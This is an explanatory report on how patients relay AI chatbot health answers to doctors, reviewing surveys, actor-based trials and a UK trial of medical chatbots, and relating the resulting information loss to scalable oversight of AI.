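# Lay users who carry AI claims to experts: evidence from medicine and its meaning for scalable oversight

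## What does it mean for a lay user to carry an AI's claim to an expert?

People who lack medical, legal or technical training often ask an AI chatbot a question and then take the answer to someone who has that training. A patient may repeat a suggested diagnosis to a doctor, someone suing without a lawyer may file an argument that a model drafted, and a computer user may send a software project a bug report that a chatbot wrote. A lay intermediary is someone without expertise in a matter who takes an AI's claim about it to an expert. The claim they pass on, in whatever form, is a relayed claim. The expert checker is the doctor, judge or software maintainer who is competent to judge the claim and must decide what to do with it. Most research on these exchanges comes from medicine. It also bears on AI safety, because many proposals for keeping AI systems under human supervision rely on a competent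 person checking what the systems produce.

### One headache, two answers

Two participants in an Oxford-led British trial of medical chatbots started from the same description of a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces what each typed into GPT-4o, since retired by OpenAI. The first described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. The reply suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, fluids and ordinary painkillers. The second wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly. The reply raised meningitis and brain haemorrhage and directed the user to the emergency room.

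The trial ended once the participants had decided for themselves what to do. But suppose the first participant really had the headache, saw a doctor the next morning and mentioned what ChatGPT had suggested. The claim would have passed through four steps.

1. The user describes the problem to the model. Here the description left out that the pain began suddenly, a detail that makes doctors think of bleeding in the brain. Participants often did not know what information the model needed, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).
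2. The model answers, with nothing to go on except the typed words.
3. The user retells the answer to an expert. "ChatGPT thinks it's a migraine" is a fair summary of the first reply. It also drops the other possibility, the hedging and the advice to see a professional if the pain persisted.
4. The expert decides: accepts the claim, rejects it, or starts afresh by asking when the pain began.

The oversight chain is the series of steps from the model's output to the expert's decision. Any account of it should also include the user's opening description, which limits what the model can usefully answer. The user is the person least able to tell which details matter, yet has to choose what to tell the model and what to pass on to the expert. A doctor who hears only "migraine" cannot tell whether the model overlooked a warning sign or never received it. To find out, the doctor would need the claim's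 provenance, the record of where it came from, including the model, the prompt and the full answer.

Real chains can be longer than this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that US users sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about healthcare for someone else. If a daughter types in her father's symptoms and he repeats the answer at the clinic, two lay people stand between the model and the doctor. The expert can also speak first. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, Florida internist Jason Goldman describes patients who hear a recommendation and reply that they will ask AI about it. Any claim they bring back is then an assessment of the doctor's own advice.

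### Pasting, summarising and passing off

The user can relay an answer in three ways. The most complete is to paste it, which here includes printing it, forwarding it or showing it on a phone. The doctor in the headache case would then read that migraine was only one possibility, along with the advice to see a professional if the symptoms got worse. But if the user pastes only the answer, the doctor doesn't see the prompt, where the user left out the word "suddenly".

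A looser way to carry a claim is to summarise it, which keeps whatever the user thought important. Sometimes the model writes the summary. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes an early user who had the chatbot turn a scattered medical history into summaries to share with a physical therapist or trainer. A therapist who reads such a summary may never have seen the records behind it, and cannot tell from the fluent text what it omits.

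The user can also present the claim as their own idea. A patient who says "I wondered if it might be a migraine" gives the doctor no reason to ask about a chatbot. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* reports interviews with 20 patients, some of whom brought a chatbot's information to the appointment without saying where they got it, because they feared rejection or did not want to seem disrespectful. Others were open about the source. One man with stomach cancer recalled that the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and said that ChatGPT should examine him instead, while another patient's doctor responded warmly and admitted to using the same tools. Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston, says in Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* that patients more often try to attribute the information to something else,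 probably because they worry that he will take offence.

Estimates of how many patients don't tell their doctor about using a chatbot range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in the questions. In a survey of 1,000 patients commissioned by Zocdoc, a doctor-booking company, more than one in five said they had hidden AI use from their doctor, and nearly another quarter said they had not but would. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, asked Polish adults a broader question that did not imply intent, whether they had told their physician that they had used AI in the matter. Of the 519 who had used it before a visit, 82.5% answered no. That figure probably overstates concealment, because the researchers recruited mainly through Instagram and did not confirm that the visits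 took place, so some of the 519 may have had nobody to tell. Forgetting does not seem to be the main explanation, since among 235 who answered no and had never skipped a visit on an AI's suggestion, 86.4% cited fear of a negative reaction and 74.9% cited reluctance to undermine the doctor's authority.

*Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a smaller survey, similarly found that 90 of its 115 respondents had not discussed AI-generated information with a professional. Some patients who don't mention a chatbot still repeat its claim to a professional, while others never raise the claim at all. Only the first group carries the claim to an expert, and the survey figures do not separate the two. It is also unclear whether not disclosing AI use affects care. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, describes high use with low disclosure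 as well documented, but treats any effect on diagnosis or treatment as a working hypothesis.

### When the expert asks the AI directly

A doctor who questions an AI directly knows to include details such as "sudden onset", can see the prompt and the whole answer, and can rephrase the question to see whether the answer changes. When a patient relays the answer instead, the doctor may see neither the prompt nor the full answer, and details can get lost in the retelling. Studies of experts working with AI tools measure the first situation, so a good result there does not automatically carry over to claims that patients bring to doctors.

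Patients have little idea how common it is for doctors to use AI directly. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey (2026), 16% of US adults said that a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37% said that none had, and 46% were not sure. These figures reflect what patients notice more than what doctors do, but they suggest that some doctors don't tell patients about their AI use, just as some patients don't tell doctors about theirs.

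### Where scalable oversight comes in

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise an AI on tasks that they cannot easily judge unaided. These methods are needed because developers rely heavily on judgements of a model's output to train and test it, and those judgements become unreliable when the work is too hard for the judge to assess. The proposed methods give the judge help. In debate, for instance, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts work with a model that has more relevant knowledge than they have, and experts grade the result. Many of these methods are designed for a checker who reads the model's output. In much everyday use, the only person who reads it is a user who isn't competent to check it, and an expert hears about it later in the user's words or not at all.

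### How many people ask, and how many never reach an expert

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's July 2026 count. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users did so each week, or about 200 million people, and more than 40 million did so each day. If the company counted the same way both times, the weekly figure grew by about half in six months. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but outside data confirm that health is a large part of what people ask. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults agreed to share. Health is the largest of its 28 subjects, at one conversation in ten. The share peaks at about one in eight around five and six in the morning, when few clinics are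 open.

US surveys give similar estimates of how many adults use AI for health advice. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports 34% from the June Pew survey. A quarter of all adults in that survey used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a second KFF (2026) poll, from May, 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

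Many people now give chatbots their medical documents as well as their symptoms. In the earlier poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health, or 13% of all US adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Timing explains part of this. US law gives patients immediate online access to their records, and 28% of KFF's AI users said a major reason was that they got their results before they could discuss them with a provider. One woman in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* uploaded her biopsy report to have the terms explained, learned from the answer that she had cancer, and then made the doctor's appointment.

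Uploading a report changes the first step of the chain, because the model reads the laboratory's words instead of the patient's. It doesn't change the third step, in which the patient takes the model's answer to the doctor. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI* opens with Judith Miller, a 77-year-old from Wisconsin who asked Anthropic's model Claude to explain an imaging study and took its analysis to her follow-up appointment. Even if Claude received the complete report, her doctor still depended on her to learn what it had answered.

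Many AI answers never reach an expert. KFF found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice followed up with a mental health professional. The subgroups are small, so the margins of error are six and eight percentage points. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked an AI about their physical health and then not followed up, about twice the share among older adults.

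In a late 2025 survey of 5,660 adults, published in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 84% of recent AI health users still saw a provider, while 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. This is compatible with KFF's survey, since someone can see a doctor about a bad knee and never mention the rash that a chatbot explained. Not every missing follow-up is a failure, as many health questions don't need a doctor. For the oversight chain, KFF's 58% is best read as an upper limit on the share of users who carry an AI's claim to an expert, because it counts people who went to a professional, and some of them will have said nothing about the AI's answer.

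### Why medicine is the best-studied case

Patients have brought online information to their doctors for more than 25 years. For most of that time, researchers have studied the "internet-informed patient", someone who looks up health information online before or after seeing a doctor. No other profession has a comparable record of lay people arriving with answers from a machine. Medicine also suits research because consultations are frequent and a panel of doctors can often agree on what the right advice was.

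People who work in healthcare tend to see patients' use of chatbots as a continuation of their use of Google. Tan (2026), a Sydney GP, recalls in *AI-informed patients* that doctors adapted when patients began arriving with Google searches, and calls AI the next iteration. One patient had discussed her knee scan with ChatGPT and came in with specific questions about surgery, which made for one of Tan's best consultations that week. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) describes hearing repeatedly at patient safety workshops in October 2026 that patients now use AI where they once used Google, and that some use it to critique the treatment they have been given.

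The older studies are a good guide to how doctors react to a patient who arrives with an outside opinion, but a weaker guide to how doctors can check that opinion. A web page is much the same for everyone who opens it, so a doctor who doubts what a patient found can look at the page. A chatbot's answer depends on the user's wording, as the two headaches show, and some of the cancer patients complained of getting different answers to the same question. The doctor therefore needs the patient's own transcript to check what the patient read.

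## What did patients' internet searches do to doctors' time, trust and decisions?

Murray, Lo and colleagues (2003) give the fullest early account of how doctors deal with patients' internet findings in *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*. Between November 2000 and February 2001, they mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 2,000 US physicians, and 1,050 completed it. Of these, 85% had seen at least one patient who brought information from the internet to a visit, but 59% said that fewer than a fifth of their patients had done so.

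To limit errors of memory, the researchers asked about only the most recent visit at which a patient had brought something from the internet. Half of the sample received these questions, and the other half answered similar questions about drug advertisements. In the first half, 430 doctors had such a visit to describe, so the results on time, trust and decisions rest on about 400 doctors, not 1,050.

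About three-quarters of the doctors rated the information these patients brought as at least somewhat accurate, though only 8% called it very accurate. More of them, 82%, rated it at least somewhat relevant. The doctors believed that the patient wanted their opinion on the information in 90% of cases, a change of medication in 31%, a test in 26% and a referral to a specialist in 13%.

### Time

Of the doctors who described such a visit, 38% said the information had made it less efficient, 16% said it had helped and 45% saw no difference. Inaccurate information seems to have taken up more time than accurate information. Among doctors who judged the information inaccurate, 58% reported a less efficient visit, compared with 31% of the rest. The figure was 71% among doctors who felt that the patient was challenging their authority. Doctors who saw more than 100 patients a week were also more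 likely to report lost time, even after the researchers allowed for other factors.

Nobody timed the visits, so these are impressions, but doctors in other countries report much the same. *Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients* (Lu and Schulz, 2024) reviewed 22 studies of doctors' views and found that doctors generally regard internet-informed patients as more demanding of time and information than other patients. Even doctors who welcomed the searches said they had too little time to go through the results. *Consulting “Dr. Google”* (Arruda, Ayoub and colleagues, 2025) put similar questions to 92 doctors at a large public hospital in São Paulo, Brazil. About 40% rated the effect on time efficiency as negative and 13% as positive, which is close to the American result.

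Patients tend to see the same visits more favourably. *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Tan and Goonawardene, 2017) reviewed 18 studies, nearly all of which asked patients rather than doctors. Most patients in those studies felt that searching beforehand had made the consultation more effective. Cancer patients in Taiwan, for instance, said they could follow their doctor's jargon better. Both accounts can be right, because a patient who asks more and better questions may leave satisfied even if the visit runs over and delays the doctor's next appointment.

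### Trust, and the doctor who feels challenged

Of the American doctors, 38% said that the information had improved their relationship with the patient, 54% saw no change and 8% said that it had made the relationship worse. Murray and colleagues found that the factor that most set the bad visits apart was whether the doctor felt that the patient was challenging their authority. Seventeen percent of the doctors felt this.

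They report that association as an odds ratio. Of the 68 doctors who felt challenged, 35% said that the relationship had worsened, so the odds were 35 to 65, or about 0.54. Of the 337 who did not feel challenged, 3% said so, which gives odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.03. Dividing 0.54 by 0.03 gives an odds ratio of roughly 17, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same in both groups. Doctors who felt challenged were only about 12 times as likely to report a worse relationship (35% against 3%). The odds ratio is larger because odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when an outcome is fairly common in one of the groups.

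Several factors in the survey occur together. For example, doctors more often refuse requests they think are inappropriate, and either the request or the refusal could make the visit go badly. The researchers used a regression to estimate each factor's contribution with the others held constant. The adjusted odds ratios were 14.9 for feeling challenged, 9.9 for a request the doctor thought inappropriate, 4.6 for a patient who did not seem to take responsibility for their health, and 4.0 for a doctor who did not do what the patient wanted.

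The data are too thin to show whether doctors mind being challenged more than they mind an inappropriate request. The 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted odds ratios overlap almost completely, at 5.5 to 40.5 for feeling challenged and 2.7 to 36.4 for an inappropriate request. They are this wide because only about 30 doctors reported a worse relationship. Before adjustment, the odds ratio was larger for an inappropriate request, at around 33. A quarter of the doctors who thought the request inappropriate reported a worse relationship, compared with 1% of the others.

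The firmer result is that doctors' feeling of being challenged was the only factor that independently predicted a worse result on all four of the survey's measures: the doctor-patient relationship, the efficiency of the visit, the quality of care and the patient's health. Inaccurate information independently predicted a worse result only for the patient's health.

Even so, the survey cannot show that feeling challenged caused any harm. Each doctor reported both the supposed cause and the supposed effect from memory, in the same questionnaire. A doctor who left a visit irritated may later have described the patient as challenging. Or the relationship may already have been poor, which could have led the patient to search the internet and also made the doctor quick to feel challenged. The ratings of care and health have the same weakness, because nobody checked medical records to see whether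 the patients did worse. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time cannot determine causes, and that they had no objective data on whether the requests were really inappropriate.

Patients' answers suggest the same. Murray's group also surveyed 3,209 members of the American public, and Tan and Goonawardene report that when patients thought the doctor felt threatened by the information, 49% were seriously dissatisfied with the consultation. Only 4% thought the relationship had worsened, so patients can apparently be dissatisfied with a consultation and still trust the doctor.

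Doctors in other countries did not all share the American doctors' mild overall view. Lu and Schulz cite a survey of 493 South Korean doctors in which 25.6% thought discussing internet information harmed the relationship and 16.6% thought it helped. In São Paulo, about 32% of doctors rated the effect negatively and 28% positively. Differences in culture and in the survey questions may each explain part of the gap. The Brazilian doctors gave a general opinion, which a few memorable arguments can influence, while the Americans described only their most recent visit.

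Luo, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Online Health Information Seeking on Physician-Patient Relationships*, tried to determine whether the overall effect was positive or negative by counting papers. They classed 31 of the 53 papers they included as finding a positive effect, 14 as neutral and 8 as negative. This count is a crude measure because it gives equal weight to interviews with 15 British women about hormone replacement therapy (positive) and survey data on 29,647 Chinese citizens (negative). It also adds less to Tan and Goonawardene's earlier review than the larger number of papers suggests, because the 53 include nearly all of that review's 18 studies.

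Six of the eight negative papers concern China. Luo and colleagues attribute this to very short consultations, poor online information and heavy news coverage of malpractice and disputes with doctors. Some of those papers relate general internet use to general trust in doctors, which differs from what happens when a patient brings a printout to a consultation. Someone who distrusts doctors after reading about a scandal, for example, may not have brought any doctor a claim to check.

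### Going along with a request that seems wrong

Doctors often gave patients at least part of what they asked for even when they thought the request was inappropriate, which does not fit well with the idea of an expert who checks a claim and acts on the result. In Murray and colleagues' survey, 128 doctors thought that the patient's request was not appropriate for the patient's health. Of these, 4% did everything the patient wanted, 59% did part of it and 37% refused. Their judgement clearly had some effect, since only 9% of the doctors without such doubts refused.

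How bad this is depends on what doctors meant by "partially", which the questionnaire did not define. They probably used the word broadly, since half of the doctors whose patient wanted only an opinion also said they had only "partially" done what the patient wanted. A doctor who talked a patient out of a scan and ordered a blood test instead could have ticked the same box as one who prescribed part of an inappropriate treatment. About five doctors (4%) complied fully, so the true share who gave patients something inappropriate is somewhere between 4% and 63%, and the survey cannot narrow that range.

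Murray and colleagues suggest that doctors agree to patients' requests to protect the relationship and to save time. Their figures fit the first motive well. The relationship worsened in 27% of visits where the doctor refused, 6% where the doctor partly complied and none where the doctor complied fully. The evidence for the second motive is weaker. Doctors who refused were about twice as likely to report a less efficient visit as those who complied fully (59% against 27%), but refusal was not among the factors still associated with lower efficiency after adjustment. An awkward request may take time whether or not the doctor agrees to it.

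In the oversight chain, this means an expert's decision can differ from their judgement. Someone who later reads in the patient's notes that the doctor ordered the test would reasonably assume the doctor thought it worth doing. Some doctors in this survey ordered tests they did not think were worth doing, and no one could tell this from the order alone.

Arruda and colleagues call this behaviour defensive medicine, which they define as including unnecessary tests ordered to satisfy patients and avoid conflict. They give a much higher figure for it, stating that 65.2% of their doctors practised it. They inferred this by adding the 57.6% who said they partly met patients' requests to the 7.6% who said they met them completely. The question did not cover whether the tests were unnecessary or why the doctor agreed, and 44.5% of the same doctors said they had considered a patient's request appropriate,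 in which case agreeing to it is good practice. The Brazilian figures are better read as a repeat of the American pattern, in which doctors usually comply in part, in a small, non-random sample.

### Helping with the search or shutting it down

Lu and Schulz sort doctors' ways of responding into two groups. A participative response takes the patient's information as something to work with. The doctor shows interest, goes through the material with the patient, explains where it does or doesn't apply, admits to not knowing a topic and recommends better sources. A defensive response closes the subject. The doctor may decline to discuss the material, send the patient to a specialist, or even suggest an extra charge for talking about it. Other doctors dismiss the internet as a whole. "On the Web you find everything and its opposite", a Swiss gynaecologist tells patients, before advising them to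 forget it all and listen. (This has little to do with defensive medicine. A doctor who practises defensive medicine gives in to the patient, while a doctor who responds defensively brushes the patient off.)

How doctors respond to patients' searches depends partly on the doctor. In interviews with 38 German GPs, those who saw themselves as the authority who decides and instructs discouraged patients from searching, while those who put less weight on that role recommended websites and read the findings with the patient. The response also depends on the patient, and many doctors are welcoming with some patients and defensive with others. In focus groups, Canadian family doctors said it was helpful when patients read up on a diagnosis they already had. When patients arrived with a diagnosis of their own, the doctors felt they had to defend their view, and some described frustration and anger.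 Among 17 Swiss doctors, the triggers for a defensive response included disrespect for their expertise, unwillingness to consider their advice, and signs that the patient had a poor grasp of health matters.

That last trigger is worrying because the patients who are least able to judge what they have read most need someone to go through it with them, and they may be the most likely to meet a doctor who won't. If a defensive doctor cuts the patient off at "I read on the internet", neither of them finds out whether the page was wrong or the patient misunderstood a correct one.

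Nearly all of this evidence comes from doctors describing their own conduct, and they probably make it sound better than it was. One study in the review instead used recordings of 21 consultations between oncologists and breast cancer patients. In those recordings, doctors encouraged patients to search, pointed them to reliable sites and admitted gaps in their own knowledge. The participative response therefore does occur, but it is unclear how common it is.

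Besides time, the doctors' main complaint was lack of preparation. In an Israeli survey of 118 family doctors, 58% saw a need for training in using the internet, and in a Dutch survey 53% of specialists had difficulty keeping up with which health sites were credible. British family doctors said they felt unsupported in dealing with patients whose searching fed severe anxiety about their health. Lu and Schulz point out that the calls for training came mainly from doctors who already liked the idea of internet-informed patients. Training would also need to reach doctors who would rather not discuss patients' searches, and nobody seems to have asked them what would help.

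### What patients and doctors gained

The same studies also contain much evidence in favour of patients who search. In Murray and colleagues' survey, 25% of doctors thought the information had improved the patient's care and 5% thought it had made it worse. 21% thought it had improved the patient's health and 4% thought it had harmed it. Most saw no difference in either. Three-quarters of all the doctors surveyed thought the growth of online health information was a good thing, and 77% had encouraged patients to look for it.

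Tan and Goonawardene found repeated reports of patients feeling more confident during the visit and better able to take part in it. Searching did not usually replace trust in the doctor. In a telephone survey of 2,010 Americans, most of those who had searched said it made them more comfortable with what their health provider told them. Some people searched before the visit to prepare questions, and others searched afterwards to fill in what the doctor had not explained. In Brazil, about 39% of patients agreed that they received a better explanation of their illness when they brought internet information to the doctor, and 16% disagreed.

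Talking about the information seems to matter more than having read it. In a study of 120 patients at an American rheumatology clinic, both patients and doctors were more satisfied with appointments at which the information came up, even if the patient did not say it came from the internet. In Saudi Arabia, 72% of outpatients who had searched and then told the doctor thought it had helped the relationship. Both results are open to selection bias, because many patients keep what they read to themselves and those who speak up may already get on well with their doctor. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether the patient's information was correct.

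Some doctors said that patients' searches had improved their care. Israeli doctors quoted by Lu and Schulz said that internet-informed patients had helped them to reach a diagnosis or find the right specialist. One cardiologist described going straight to the computer when a patient mentioned something unfamiliar, and sometimes adopting it, so that "you become a slightly better doctor". In São Paulo, 64% of doctors agreed that internet information encourages patients to seek treatment for under-treated conditions. Doctors recalled helpful cases in interviews, but nobody counted them, so it is impossible to tell how often a patient's search catches a mistake and how often it introduces one.

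### Actors who asked for antidepressants

Experiments with actors avoid most of these problems. Researchers train an actor to present the same symptoms at every visit and decide at random what the actor will ask for. If doctors' treatment differs depending on the request, the request must be the reason, since real patients' personalities, histories and relationships with the doctor can't explain the difference. The researchers also don't have to rely on the doctor's memory to learn what the doctor did.

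Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, ran such a trial with 152 family doctors and general internists in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. The actors made 298 unannounced visits between May 2003 and May 2004. They played patients with major depression in about half of the visits and patients with an adjustment disorder, a low mood that follows a stressful event, in the rest. Antidepressants are a standard treatment for major depression, but the case for using them for an adjustment disorder is doubtful. A third of the actors asked for a particular brand of antidepressant, a third asked about medication in general and a third made no request. Doctors suspected an actor in only 13% of visits.

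| What the doctor did | No request | General request | Request for a brand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribed an antidepressant for major depression | 31% | 76% | 53% |
| Prescribed an antidepressant for adjustment disorder | 10% | 39% | 55% |
| Offered minimally acceptable care for major depression | 56% | 98% | 90% |

The second row supports what Murray and colleagues could only suggest, that patients' requests change what doctors do. When patients with a doubtful need for an antidepressant asked for one by brand name, prescribing rose from 10% to 55%.

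In the last row, minimally acceptable care meant at least one of an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health professional or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Despite this low standard, 44% of the actors who described major depression and asked for nothing left without any of the three, compared with 2% of those who made a general request. For a person with untreated depression, asking about medication would have prevented a serious omission, and the doctor would not have known how close they had come to making it.

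Doctors' prescribing also matched the patient's condition more closely after a general request than after a request for a brand. With no request, doctors prescribed antidepressants 21 percentage points more often for depression than for adjustment disorder. The gap widened to 37 points with a general request and disappeared with a brand request. Each group had only about 50 visits, so each gap has a margin of error of 15 to 20 points and its exact size is uncertain. But the difference between a 37-point gap and none is large enough to take seriously. Patients who asked whether medication might help seem to have prompted doctors to think about depression, whereas those who asked for a brand seem to have drawn attention to the product.

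Other results from the trial fit that interpretation. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) reports that doctors were more likely to evaluate patients thoroughly for depression and ask about suicidal thoughts after a general request than after a request for a brand or no request at all. The general request thus led to a fuller history as well as more treatment.

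Requests for medication also affected diagnosis. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), doctors considered and recorded a mental health diagnosis for 88% of the actors with depression who asked for medication, compared with 65% of those who did not. Among actors portraying adjustment disorder, the figures were 50% and 18%. Some doctors probably gave in to requests they knew were wrong, but others seem to have become convinced that the patient had a mental health problem. Adjustment disorder is a mental health problem, so they were right about that even if the prescription was questionable. Asking doctors about their doubts could identify those who gave in knowingly, but not those who had been persuaded.

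It is unclear how far this result carries over to patients who bring an internet printout or a chatbot's answer. The actors in the trial made requests that imitated the effect of drug advertising. They asked for a treatment, while many people who search bring a possible diagnosis or a question about a test result. The actors were also strangers to the doctors, and a GP who has known a patient for ten years might find it easier or harder to say no. The trial does show that a few words from a patient, with no evidence behind them, can change how often competent doctors give a treatment by tens of percentage points.

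### Patients who know when a drug won't help

In the antidepressant trial, every request was for more treatment. Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), in *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, tested patients whose knowledge was a reason for less treatment. They sent pairs of actors with identical flu-like complaints to doctors in China. Antibiotics don't work against flu, which is a viral infection, but doctors often prescribed them. One actor in each pair only described the symptoms, while the other also asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate. Because both actors saw the same doctor, differences between strict and lenient prescribers could not distort the comparison.

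The informed patients received fewer antibiotics and had smaller drug bills, and the doctors told them more about possible side effects. A lay person's knowledge corrected the expert's usual practice. The doctors presumably already knew that antibiotics don't cure flu, so the question probably taught them nothing. More likely, they inferred from it that this patient did not expect a prescription, or would notice a needless one. The doctors in Murray and colleagues' study had worried about disappointing patients who wanted something, and a patient who seems not to want a prescription removes that pressure.

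Currie and colleagues gave their actors a correct claim, so their trial did not test what a confident but mistaken patient would have achieved. The actors who asked for a brand of antidepressant for an adjustment disorder come closer to that case. In more than half of those visits, the doctor prescribed an antidepressant, though not necessarily the brand named. Neither trial involved a chatbot, but a later field experiment in China did. In both trials, the doctor heard a short question or request and could easily have asked where it came from and what else the patient had read. In the antidepressant trial, doctors did look further into the patient's condition when the actor asked a general question about medication, and those visits showed the trial's clearest benefits.

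## How much of the AI's answer reaches the expert?

The actors in the antidepressant and antibiotic trials repeated lines that researchers had written. Real patients decide what to type into a chatbot and what to repeat from its reply, and information can be lost at both points. The best measurement of these losses comes from the British trial in which two participants described the same headache and got opposite advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine having one or two of ten medical problems.

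Three doctors wrote the scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. They revised each one until they all agreed on the best of five next steps, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers counted a condition as relevant if it appeared on any of the four lists. Each scenario also included details unrelated to the illness, such as the patient's degree course, so that participants had to work out what mattered.

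The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth was a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website. For each scenario, participants chose a next step and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

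### Two losses between the model and the final answer

The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same questions directly. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of these cases. When participants asked the models, a relevant condition came up in the conversation in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants named one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

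| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.68 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.81 |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 0.72 |

On average, a relevant condition appeared in conversations 0.72 times as often as in the models' direct answers. It appeared in users' final answers at most 0.50 times as often as in the conversations (34.5 divided by 68.6). Multiplying these ratios shows that users' final answers contained a relevant condition at most 0.36 times as often as the models' direct answers. This figure does not yet account for the expert's judgement. More was lost between the conversation and the user's final answer than between the scenario and the conversation.

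Neither ratio measures only lost information. The researchers asked the models to name relevant conditions, but a user might only ask what to do about the pain, and a sensible reply to that need not name any condition. The 0.50 also includes correct final answers that didn't come from the model, since some participants must have recognised a cold or hay fever without help, so users kept fewer than half of the models' correct suggestions.

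The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34.5% of the chatbot users named one, their odds were about 0.53, so the control group's odds would be about 0.93 and its success rate about 48%. This is consistent with the figure of more than 40% in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

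The chatbot users and the control group did about equally well at choosing the next step. Around 43% of responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models themselves chose the right step in only 56.3% of cases, so users who followed them perfectly would still often have chosen the wrong one.

### What users left out of their messages

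To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which can point towards gallstones.

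Some users also narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which leave little room for a reply about anything else. One user appears to have withheld information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it later.

The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations the model was correct at first but added wrong suggestions after the user gave more detail. In two others the model wrote at length about an incidental term in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation the model gave the user both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

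The missing symptoms are only partly the users' fault. Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions. Chatbots have tended to ask few. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a Google study in which Americans tried two AI systems on their own health questions. The baseline system rarely asked for context in its first reply. Google's researchers had designed the other to ask for it, and conversations with that system were longer, averaging 4.5 turns. Participants rated the systems on qualities such as ease of use and efficiency, so it is unclear whether the extra questions led to more accurate answers.

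### Choosing from the model's suggestions

The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants chose only slightly better than chance.

A suggestion counted as correct if any one of four doctors had thought it worth considering. This standard already allowed for conditions that tests would later rule out, which are normal in a doctor's early list of possible diagnoses. The low precision therefore means that about two-thirds of the models' suggestions had not occurred to any of the four doctors.

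Participants had little information to help them choose. Two of them seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant steered the conversation back after Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and reached the right conclusion. Lay people can evidently catch some errors, but the trial gives no count of how often they did.

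### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers could have predicted little of this from the usual tests. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's score with its users' results. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well users did. In several cases, a model correctly answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

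The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. Their choices were also much more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or none did.

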